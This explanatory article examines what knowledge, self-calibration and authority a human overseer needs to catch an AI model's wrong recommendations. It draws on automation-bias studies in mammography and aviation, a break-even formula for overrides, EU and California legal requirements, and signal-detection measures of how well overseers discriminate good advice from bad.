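# What competence a human overseer needs to challenge a model's recommendation

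## What an overseer does and how oversight fails

In human oversight of a model, a computer model recommends a decision and a person, the overseer, makes it. The overseer reviews the recommendation and may accept, change or reject it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override. Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts work this way, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight is usually meant to catch the model's errors before they harm a patient or an applicant, but adding a person does not guarantee this. *Human oversight of AI*, an essay in the psychology magazine In-Mind, points out that a doctor's presence can raise patients' trust in an AI tool without making its diagnoses any more accurate.

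### Four outcomes

In breast screening, a radiologist, called a reader, examines X-ray images of a woman's breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Some programmes have two readers examine every set of images. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied what happens when a model replaces the first reader. A human second reader then agrees with the model's assessment or overturns it. The second reader oversees the model and has both the images needed to check its assessment and the training to interpret them.

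The model can be right or wrong, and the reader can accept or override, so each case ends in one of four ways.

| | Reader accepts | Reader overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Right decision: both recall a woman who has cancer | Underreliance: the model recommends recall, the woman has cancer, and the reader decides against recall |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance: the model finds nothing, the woman has cancer, and the reader agrees with the model | Error caught: the model finds nothing, and the reader recalls the woman anyway |

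Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and overriding wrong ones, case by case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and adopted a definition that requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. By this definition, a reader who agrees with everything an accurate model recommends is not relying on it appropriately, even with a good record, because the same reader would have agreed with the model's errors too.

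Underreliance is easy to overlook because the word "oversight" suggests that more intervention is better. The In-Mind essay describes a hypothetical hospital tool that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, reviewed by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. In 100 cases, the tool would make ten errors. A doctor who corrected all ten but replaced ten of the 90 correct diagnoses with wrong ones would leave accuracy at 90%, the same as without a doctor.

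People in experiments often reject good advice and fail to correct bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who received AI advice without explanations followed it 69.9% of the time when it was right and corrected it 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

### Wrong prompts and silent failures

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, which call for different kinds of vigilance. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Errors of omission are also overreliance, because the absence of a flag works as a recommendation to do nothing.

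Skitka measured both kinds in the same experiment, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka had told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

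Over 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one person followed none. Yet the group with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 in 100 against about 84. An organisation that looked only at total performance would have correctly concluded that the aid was worth having, but would not have noticed that its users often failed to catch its mistakes.

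### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help, whereas reliance is behaviour that an observer can see when a person accepts or rejects the system's advice. The two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), so the stated attitude accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (r²).

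People can also rely on a tool they do not much trust. The students in Skitka's study guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) drew on a study of mammogram readers whose software marked suspicious areas on the images. They found signs of automation bias alongside reported mistrust of the software. One explanation they offer is that people can turn to the computer, whatever they think of it, when a case is hard and they have no better source of information. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor way to find out whether someone will catch errors, and appointing a professed sceptic is not necessarily safe.

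### The mammography experiment

Most experiments on appropriate reliance test people with no special knowledge of the task, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Trained professionals might do better. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this possibility with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023).

Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. A category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. It was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

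The researchers sorted the radiologists by experience. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the figures for time spent reading mammograms.

| Group | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
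| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the model's suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost identically, so a hospital that observed its radiologists only in those cases could not have told the beginners from the veterans. The groups differed only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the veterans gave the correct category less than half the time. Dratsch told RSNA that the team had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers but was surprised that they also swayed the highly experienced ones.

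Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, a mistake that can send a healthy woman for further tests. They rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence in their own skill may have made these readers easier to mislead, though the experiment did not test this.

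The study's design limits what these figures can show. The researchers made up the suggestions without using an AI system, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to a machine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The combined effect on the result is hard to know, because frequent errors gave readers more chances to become suspicious than they would have in a clinic, but they also had less reason to take care without a real patient.

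More important for judging competence, the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge. The inexperienced readers scored 79.7% with correct suggestions, so the fall to 19.8% combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If they would have rated, say, 40% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their score by about 20 points, not 60.

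Two smaller studies compared readers' performance with and without AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 normal cases that the tool wrongly marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weakened blood vessels) in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

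These results tentatively suggest that experience protects better against a false alarm than against a missing one. An expert can check the spot a false alarm marks and see that nothing is wrong, but a missing alarm gives the reader nothing to check. The evidence is thin. Both studies were small, Taib and colleagues packed their test set with the tool's errors, and the reading with AI always came second. Dratsch's experienced readers also went wrong on suggestions that were in plain view.

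It is also unclear how far the problem is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. In the double-reading study, second readers resisted the AI's errors more than a human colleague's. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI.

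The tools can still do more good than harm. In a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women in Sweden, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. The findings on wrong advice concern only whether the person works as a check on the model.

### Three reasons for a missed error

An overseer who accepts a wrong recommendation either could not see the error, did not look for it, or saw it and did not act. The record shows only the acceptance, not which of these failures led to it. Each failure needs a different remedy, which may not help with the other two.

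Sometimes the overseer could not have seen the error because they lacked the knowledge. A radiologist five months into reading mammograms may not recognise the right category even with unlimited time and no machine involved. Taib's readers, working without the tool, still missed more than a quarter of the cancers that it had missed. In other situations, the case itself does not contain the evidence. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time, and no single patient's chart could have shown them how often the model failed.

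In other cases the overseer had the evidence but did not look at it. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid. To find out whether such people disregard contrary evidence or never check it, Skitka gave other participants written scenarios that stated what the computer recommended, what the gauges indicated, and how reliable each was. These participants showed no general preference for the computer. Since they weighed the two sources sensibly when given both, Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges. Eye-tracking gives more direct but modest support. On the cancers the tool missed, Taib's readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often than when working alone (0.44 times a second against 0.47). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reports that both experts and novices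 pay less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for it, and that simple practice does not solve the problem.

Finally, an overseer may see the problem and let it pass. Alberdi and colleagues describe how this can happen without carelessness. A reader working alone might recall a woman because of a moderately suspicious feature. With software, the same reader may wait to see whether it marks the feature, and decide against recall when it does not. The reader has noticed the evidence but now requires more of it before acting. Readers have a respectable motive for limiting recalls, since a screening programme that recalls too many healthy women cannot cope with the ones who are ill. Alberdi and colleagues point out that requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's prompts might get them to search the full image again without lowering this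 threshold. A lack of authority can have the same effect, as when a doctor recognises that a treatment plan is wrong but has no power to change it.

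## Setting the goal and the abilities it requires

How much an overseer needs to know depends on what the organisation wants from oversight. A hospital with a diagnostic model might want final decisions to be more accurate than the model's own. It might only want to be sure that patients do no worse than they would with a doctor working alone. Or it might trust the model with ordinary cases and want someone to stop the rare error that could kill a patient. The same doctor could be good enough for one of these purposes but not another.

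### Three goals

To make more accurate decisions than the model would alone, an overseer must recognise its errors, know the right answer, and accept almost all of its correct recommendations. Otherwise, the organisation would get more accurate decisions by letting the model decide. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this goal synergy and consider it the most demanding. They consider error detection, in which a person spots and overrides bad outputs, less demanding. They consider handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, easier still.

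Doing no worse than an unaided person is a modest goal if it applies only on average. If the model is more accurate than the overseer, the overseer can meet the goal by accepting every recommendation, without any ability to challenge the model. The goal is much harder to meet if the organisation applies it to each kind of case. Taib and colleagues tested British screening readers, who found far fewer of the cancers the tool missed when they used it than when they read unaided. Women with those cancers would have been better off without the tool, however much it helped other women. To protect them, a reader must keep the skill of reading unaided and trust their own judgement when the tool finds nothing.

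Stopping rare grave errors takes narrower knowledge. A pharmacist who reviews a model's doses may have no useful opinion on whether a patient should get 40 or 45 milligrams, yet know at once that 400 would be fatal. But if the model makes one such error in 10,000 recommendations and the pharmacist reviews 2,000 a year, they will see one about every five years. That is too rare for the pharmacist to stay in practice, or for their employer to judge from the record whether they would catch one.

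### How people with AI compare with AI alone

Much of the research concerns the most demanding goal. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

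Results varied widely around the average. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most oversight does, showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a gain of 0.19, but this was not statistically significant.

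Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks and a model that was 73% accurate in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the model, which was still worse than the model alone. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the model, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the model, although their analysis did not test this.

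It is not clear that better AI has changed this. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of advanced AI, reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022–23 alone. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since found a larger loss with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had measured the AI alone. The team also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

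A more serious objection is that these experiments may underrate what a practised overseer can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and never told them whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), while in conditions without feedback they did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure was credibly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally, so this is weak evidence that feedback helps. Many real overseers also lack feedback, such as a lender who never learns whether a rejected applicant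 would have repaid the loan.

Beating the model will probably get harder as models improve. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI, reports that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can already outperform people who have access to the same systems, though such tasks are only part of a doctor's work.

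### The break-even condition

Simple arithmetic shows why an accurate model is so hard to improve on. Four quantities matter:

- *a* is the model's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right.
- *h* is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer overrides.
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that the overseer overrides.
- *r* is the chance that an override of a wrong recommendation lands on the right answer.

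The final decision is right in two situations. Either the model was right and the overseer accepted, or the model was wrong and the overseer replaced its answer with the right one. The accuracy of the final decisions is therefore:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)·*h*·*r*

Without an overseer, accuracy would be *a*. Oversight raises it only if:

(1 − *a*)·*h*·*r* > *a*·*f*

The left side is the share of cases the overseer corrects, and the right side is the share the overseer changes from right to wrong. With only two possible answers, *r* is 1, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. With more options, *r* depends on how well the overseer can do the task.

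Suppose an overseer overrides half of the wrong recommendations (*h* = 0.5) and finds the right answer in 90% of those cases (*r* = 0.9). The table shows how often that overseer can override correct recommendations before oversight does more harm than good.

| Model accuracy | Model errors in 10,000 cases | Errors the overseer corrects | Share of right advice the overseer can override before accuracy falls |
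|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 900 | 11.3% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 450 | 5.0% |
| 95% | 500 | 225 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 100 | 45 | 0.45% |

The overseer's ability to catch errors is the same in every row, but a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. An organisation that replaces a 95% accurate model with a 99% accurate one therefore needs an overseer who raises about a fifth as many false objections. Otherwise, it should expect oversight to lower accuracy.

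By the same condition, the highest model accuracy that a group of people could improve on is *hr* / (*hr* + *f*). In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, and an incorrect one 17.7% of the time when it was right. At those rates, they would improve on a model only if it was right less than about 72% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the figure is about 49%. These estimates are rough because they count small and large rating errors equally and assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model, when in practice people might override it less.

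An organisation that later learns the right answers can test the condition without knowing the model's accuracy. It only needs to review the cases in which the overseer overrode the model and check whether the overrides corrected more errors than they introduced.

### When some errors cost more

Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If correcting an error prevents a harm of size *B*, and spoiling a right recommendation causes a harm of size *C*, oversight is worthwhile when:

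(1 − *a*)·*h*·*r*·*B* > *a*·*f*·*C*

Suppose a screening model's "no recall" recommendations are right 99% of the time, and a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall. With the same values of *h* and *r*, the second reader can wrongly override up to 9.1% of the correct recommendations, rather than 0.45%. In 10,000 such cases, that would mean up to 900 needless recalls to find 45 cancers. A programme might consider this worthwhile and still lack the staff to examine 900 more women.

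When the model recommends recall, a wrong override becomes the more serious error, because it means a missed cancer. If half of those recommendations are right, the reader could wrongly dismiss up to 45% of them with both errors weighted equally, but only 2.25% with a missed cancer weighted as 20 times worse. A competent reader therefore needs to be more willing to override a recommendation against recall than one for it. How much worse one error is than the other is a value judgment, and the organisation should make it explicitly so that readers don't each apply their own.

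For rare grave errors, *B* may be so large that oversight is worthwhile even though it lowers overall accuracy. A hospital that set up oversight to catch such errors should not judge its overseers by overall accuracy.

### The abilities an overseer needs

To meet the break-even condition, an overseer needs to know the subject independently of the model, know where the model fails, know how accurate their own judgments are, and have the power to act.

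Subject knowledge determines whether the overseer can see an error and replace it with the right answer. That knowledge has to be independent of the model's, because a person who makes the same mistakes as the model cannot correct them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. A doctor who diagnoses 80% of cases correctly might get only half right among those the model gets wrong, if both find the same cases hard. A test that covers all kinds of cases would then overstate the doctor's value as a check on the model.

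An overseer who knows where the model fails can tell which recommendations deserve a closer look. Overall accuracy helps little, because it does not separate the kinds of case the model nearly always gets right from those it often gets wrong. Overseers can rarely learn the difference from their own cases, and the clinicians who used the Epic Sepsis Model could not, so someone has to collect the error figures and share them with overseers.

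Overseers need to know how accurate they are because a disagreement does not show who is wrong. Suppose a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an overseer answers 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 230 times, with the model right in 190 and the overseer in 40. An overseer who overrides the model in every disagreement will overturn nearly five right answers for each wrong one they correct. To improve on the model, they have to recognise the kinds of case in which they are more likely than the model to be right. Too little confidence is also a problem, because an overseer who always defers corrects none of the model's errors.

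Power to act means that an override changes what happens. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button or a workplace where the person's interventions are ignored by default. Power to act also requires time, because an overseer with a few seconds per case may be able to press the button but not to find out whether they should. It also requires standing within the organisation, which US bank supervisors include in "effective challenge", their standard for reviewing models.

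### Other lists, and whether any is sufficient

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
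- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which someone who is exhausted or has stopped paying attention may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who overrides a university admissions model whenever it ranks people of colour highly fails this condition despite meeting the other three.

They describe competence as knowing what a task requires and being able to do it. They don't list it as a condition, but treat it as something that makes a person more likely to meet the conditions.

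Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) propose a more practical list for medicine in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarises it, clinicians must understand the system and have enough time to check its output, the authority to dispute its advice, and a workable way to step in. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on healthcare AI safety, restates the need for time as "cognitive space", which suggests that clinicians also need freedom from competing demands.

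Both lists include the power to act, which van de Sande and colleagues divide more finely. Sterz and colleagues' epistemic access covers knowledge of both the subject and the model, whereas van de Sande and colleagues' medical list includes only knowledge of the system, presumably because clinicians already have medical training. Neither list includes overseers' knowledge of their own accuracy, although epistemic access could be stretched to cover it.

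An overseer can, by any ordinary reading, meet all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions and still make decisions less accurate. Suppose an alert, well-meaning specialist can change any output of a model that is 99% accurate. In 10,000 cases, the specialist corrects 45 of the model's 100 errors but also overrides 1% of its correct recommendations, introducing 99 new errors. Sterz and colleagues could reply that the specialist did not know enough, because they count a person's knowledge as sufficient only when it lets the person achieve the relevant objectives. But then nobody can tell whether an overseer meets the definition without measuring results. They deliberately leave the required level of knowledge vague because it differs between settings, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough, which a body that licenses overseers would have to decide.

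Sterz and colleagues give a different counterexample to the medical list. A manager who uses AI to select job applicants may also have to check that the selection is fair. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker, the manager has a reason not to correct it. Such a manager could have the knowledge, time, authority and means to intervene, and still let unfair recommendations through.

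A person can have all four abilities set out above and not use them. The abilities also don't help when the case contains no sign of the error. For Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends partly on whether errors are detectable at all, which depends on the task and the system as much as on the person. Some goals don't require all four abilities. Someone who is much better than the model at the task may improve on it while knowing little about how it fails, and the pharmacist who looks only for fatal doses doesn't need a precise idea of their own accuracy in ordinary cases. The list is most useful for choosing and equipping an overseer, but finding out whether the choice was good requires measurement.

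### What the law requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Article 14(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 3 defines "AI literacy" but does not define "competence".

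In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no changes to Articles 14(4) and 26(2). The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This probably matters little for overseers of high-risk systems, because Article 26(2) still requires competence. AI literacy would not be enough for them anyway. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility,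 calls it "necessary but insufficient" and adds that clinicians need time, authority, and enough information to challenge the system's outputs.

The Act helps overseers more with knowledge of the model than with the other kinds of knowledge. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy, any known circumstances that may affect it and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. An overseer needs these facts to know where to look, but has to take them on trust. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a paper on medical ethics, objects that clinicians are accountable for overseeing a system that they, and often their hospital, cannot independently verify. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14(4) covers the system's output but not its input, and an overseer may need to know what data the model received to see that its recommendation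 rests on a mistake.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Most clinical AI falls outside it because a clinician formally makes the decision, so the doctor's involvement, which is meant to protect the patient, may also weaken the patient's legal claim to an explanation. The article does not specify what the doctor must know or how closely they must examine the recommendation.

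California's privacy regulations are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, the state privacy agency's response to public comments, they apply when a business uses this technology to make a significant decision. A business is exempt if its process has "human involvement". Under the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* confirms that the final version kept this exception.

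| Ability | EU AI Act | California's definition of human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent subject knowledge | "Necessary competence" and training, neither of them defined | Reviewer must analyse other relevant information, but needs no stated qualification |
| Knowledge of where the model fails | Overseers must be able to understand its limitations, and the instructions must state its accuracy | Reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, with no mention of error rates |
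| Knowledge of one's own accuracy | Not mentioned, though awareness of automation bias comes close | Not mentioned |
| Power to act | Authority, support, and the ability to override or stop the system, with no mention of time | Authority to make or change the decision, with no mention of time |

Knowing about automation bias is a weak substitute for knowing one's own accuracy. An overseer can know that people in general defer too much to machines without knowing whether they do so themselves, or when deferring would be right. California's definition also gives businesses a reason to add a reviewer, since doing so can take a decision outside the rules. But the definition does not depend on whether the reviewer catches errors, so the specialist who corrected 45 errors and changed 99 right answers to wrong ones could fully satisfy it.

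## Measuring whether an overseer can tell good advice from bad

An organisation can meet most legal requirements for oversight without finding out whether its overseers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the overseer has had training, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while someone recorded whether they detected and corrected its errors.

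The checklist is cheaper than empirical tests, which need people who know how to run studies. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing when a checklist gives an unclear result. But an overseer who misses every error can still clearly pass the checklist, and under that rule would not be tested.

### Why the override rate is not enough

The override rate, the share of recommendations that an overseer rejects, is the easiest figure to get from a system's records. But a manager can't safely infer rubber-stamping from a low rate or independence from a high one. Suppose three overseers review the same 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

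| Overseer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 20% | 92 |
| Ben | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% | 68 |
| Carla | 19 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 35% | 83 |

Ana and Ben have the same override rate, but Ben rejects one in five of the right recommendations and one in five of the wrong ones, as if he were choosing at random. Without an overseer, 80 decisions would be correct, compared with 92 under Ana and 68 under Ben.

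The agreement rate has the same flaw, since it is 100% minus the override rate. It also doesn't show why people agreed. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person who agrees with a model may have followed its advice or reached the same answer alone. Their review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched to the model's answer.

A trust questionnaire is even less useful to the organisation, because stated trust only weakly predicts behaviour and does not show whether an overseer can tell which recommendations are wrong.

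### Discrimination and the override threshold

An overseer's override rate reflects both discrimination, the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and the override threshold, the amount of doubt the overseer needs before overriding. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to oversight, with the model's errors as the signal.

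The theory treats an overseer's doubt about each recommendation as a quantity. Doubt about correct recommendations follows a bell curve, and doubt about wrong ones follows a second bell curve, which is centred higher if the overseer has any ability to recognise them. The overseer overrides a recommendation when doubt passes a threshold. Because the curves overlap, any threshold will let through some wrong recommendations or block some correct ones, and usually both.

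Two rates from the break-even condition are enough to estimate where the curves and the threshold lie. Signal detection theory calls *h*, the share of wrong recommendations overridden, the **hit rate**, and *f*, the share of right ones overridden, the **false alarm rate**. The function *z* converts each rate into a distance on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

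d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

*c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the same formulas to study when language models act, calls a positive *c* conservative. An overseer with a positive *c* needs a lot of doubt before overriding, while one with a negative *c* overrides on slight doubt.

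Ana's hit rate of 80% converts to 0.842 and her false alarm rate of 5% converts to −1.645, so her d′ is about 2.49 and her *c* is 0.40. Carla's d′ is also 2.49, but her *c* is −0.40. They are equally good at recognising errors, and Carla makes fewer correct decisions only because she overrides on less doubt. Her employer could ask her to be more selective. Ben's d′ is zero, so telling him to override more or less often would not make him better at recognising errors.

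An overseer with a neutral threshold (*c* = 0) and a d′ of 1 would override 69% of wrong recommendations and 31% of right ones. With a d′ of 2 the figures would be 84% and 16%, and with a d′ of 3 they would be 93% and 7%.

The formulas don't give a finite result when an overseer catches all the errors or none, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong recommendations, and does the same with false alarms and correct recommendations. An overseer who catches 14 errors out of 14 then gets a hit rate of 14.5/15, or 96.7%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true of a particular task.

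Low discrimination seems to be common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI's advice contradicted their first answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time if the advice was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about −0.63. (Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit, so their *c* has the opposite sign.) These people rejected too much advice and were poor at choosing which advice to reject.

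The better remedy differed between tasks. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they could have gained a lot by accepting more advice. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were slightly more accurate than the AI and had a nearly neutral threshold, so only better discrimination would have helped much.

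The two measures also help narrow down why an overseer missed an error. Someone who could not see the error, or did not look for it, will have a low d′. Someone who noticed it but let it pass, whether from caution or because their manager discourages overrides, will have a high *c*. To separate lack of knowledge from lack of attention, an organisation can give the overseer a similar case without the model and with plenty of time. If the overseer then gets the answer right, lack of knowledge was probably not the problem.

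### A gain in accuracy without a gain in discrimination

An experiment by Mishra and colleagues, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows why the distinction matters. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had bought or assessed used cars before, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. For each car, they saw photographs, specifications and an AI model's verdict. Three automotive experts decided the right answers without seeing the AI's verdicts. Each participant judged 16 cars, and the AI was right about 12 of them.

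The researchers had asked the model to judge each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. Every participant saw the overall verdict. The experiment used a 2×2 design with four groups of 60. Half the participants also saw the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, and half received written explanations.

| What participants saw | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | d′ | *c* | Correct decisions |
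|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 36.4% | 27.9% | 0.24 | 0.47 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 40.0% | 28.1% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 63.9% |
| With both | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 66.9% |

The values of d′ and *c* are calculated here from each group's pooled rates because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, too few to estimate one person's discrimination. Pooling people with different thresholds tends to give a lower d′ than a typical individual would have.

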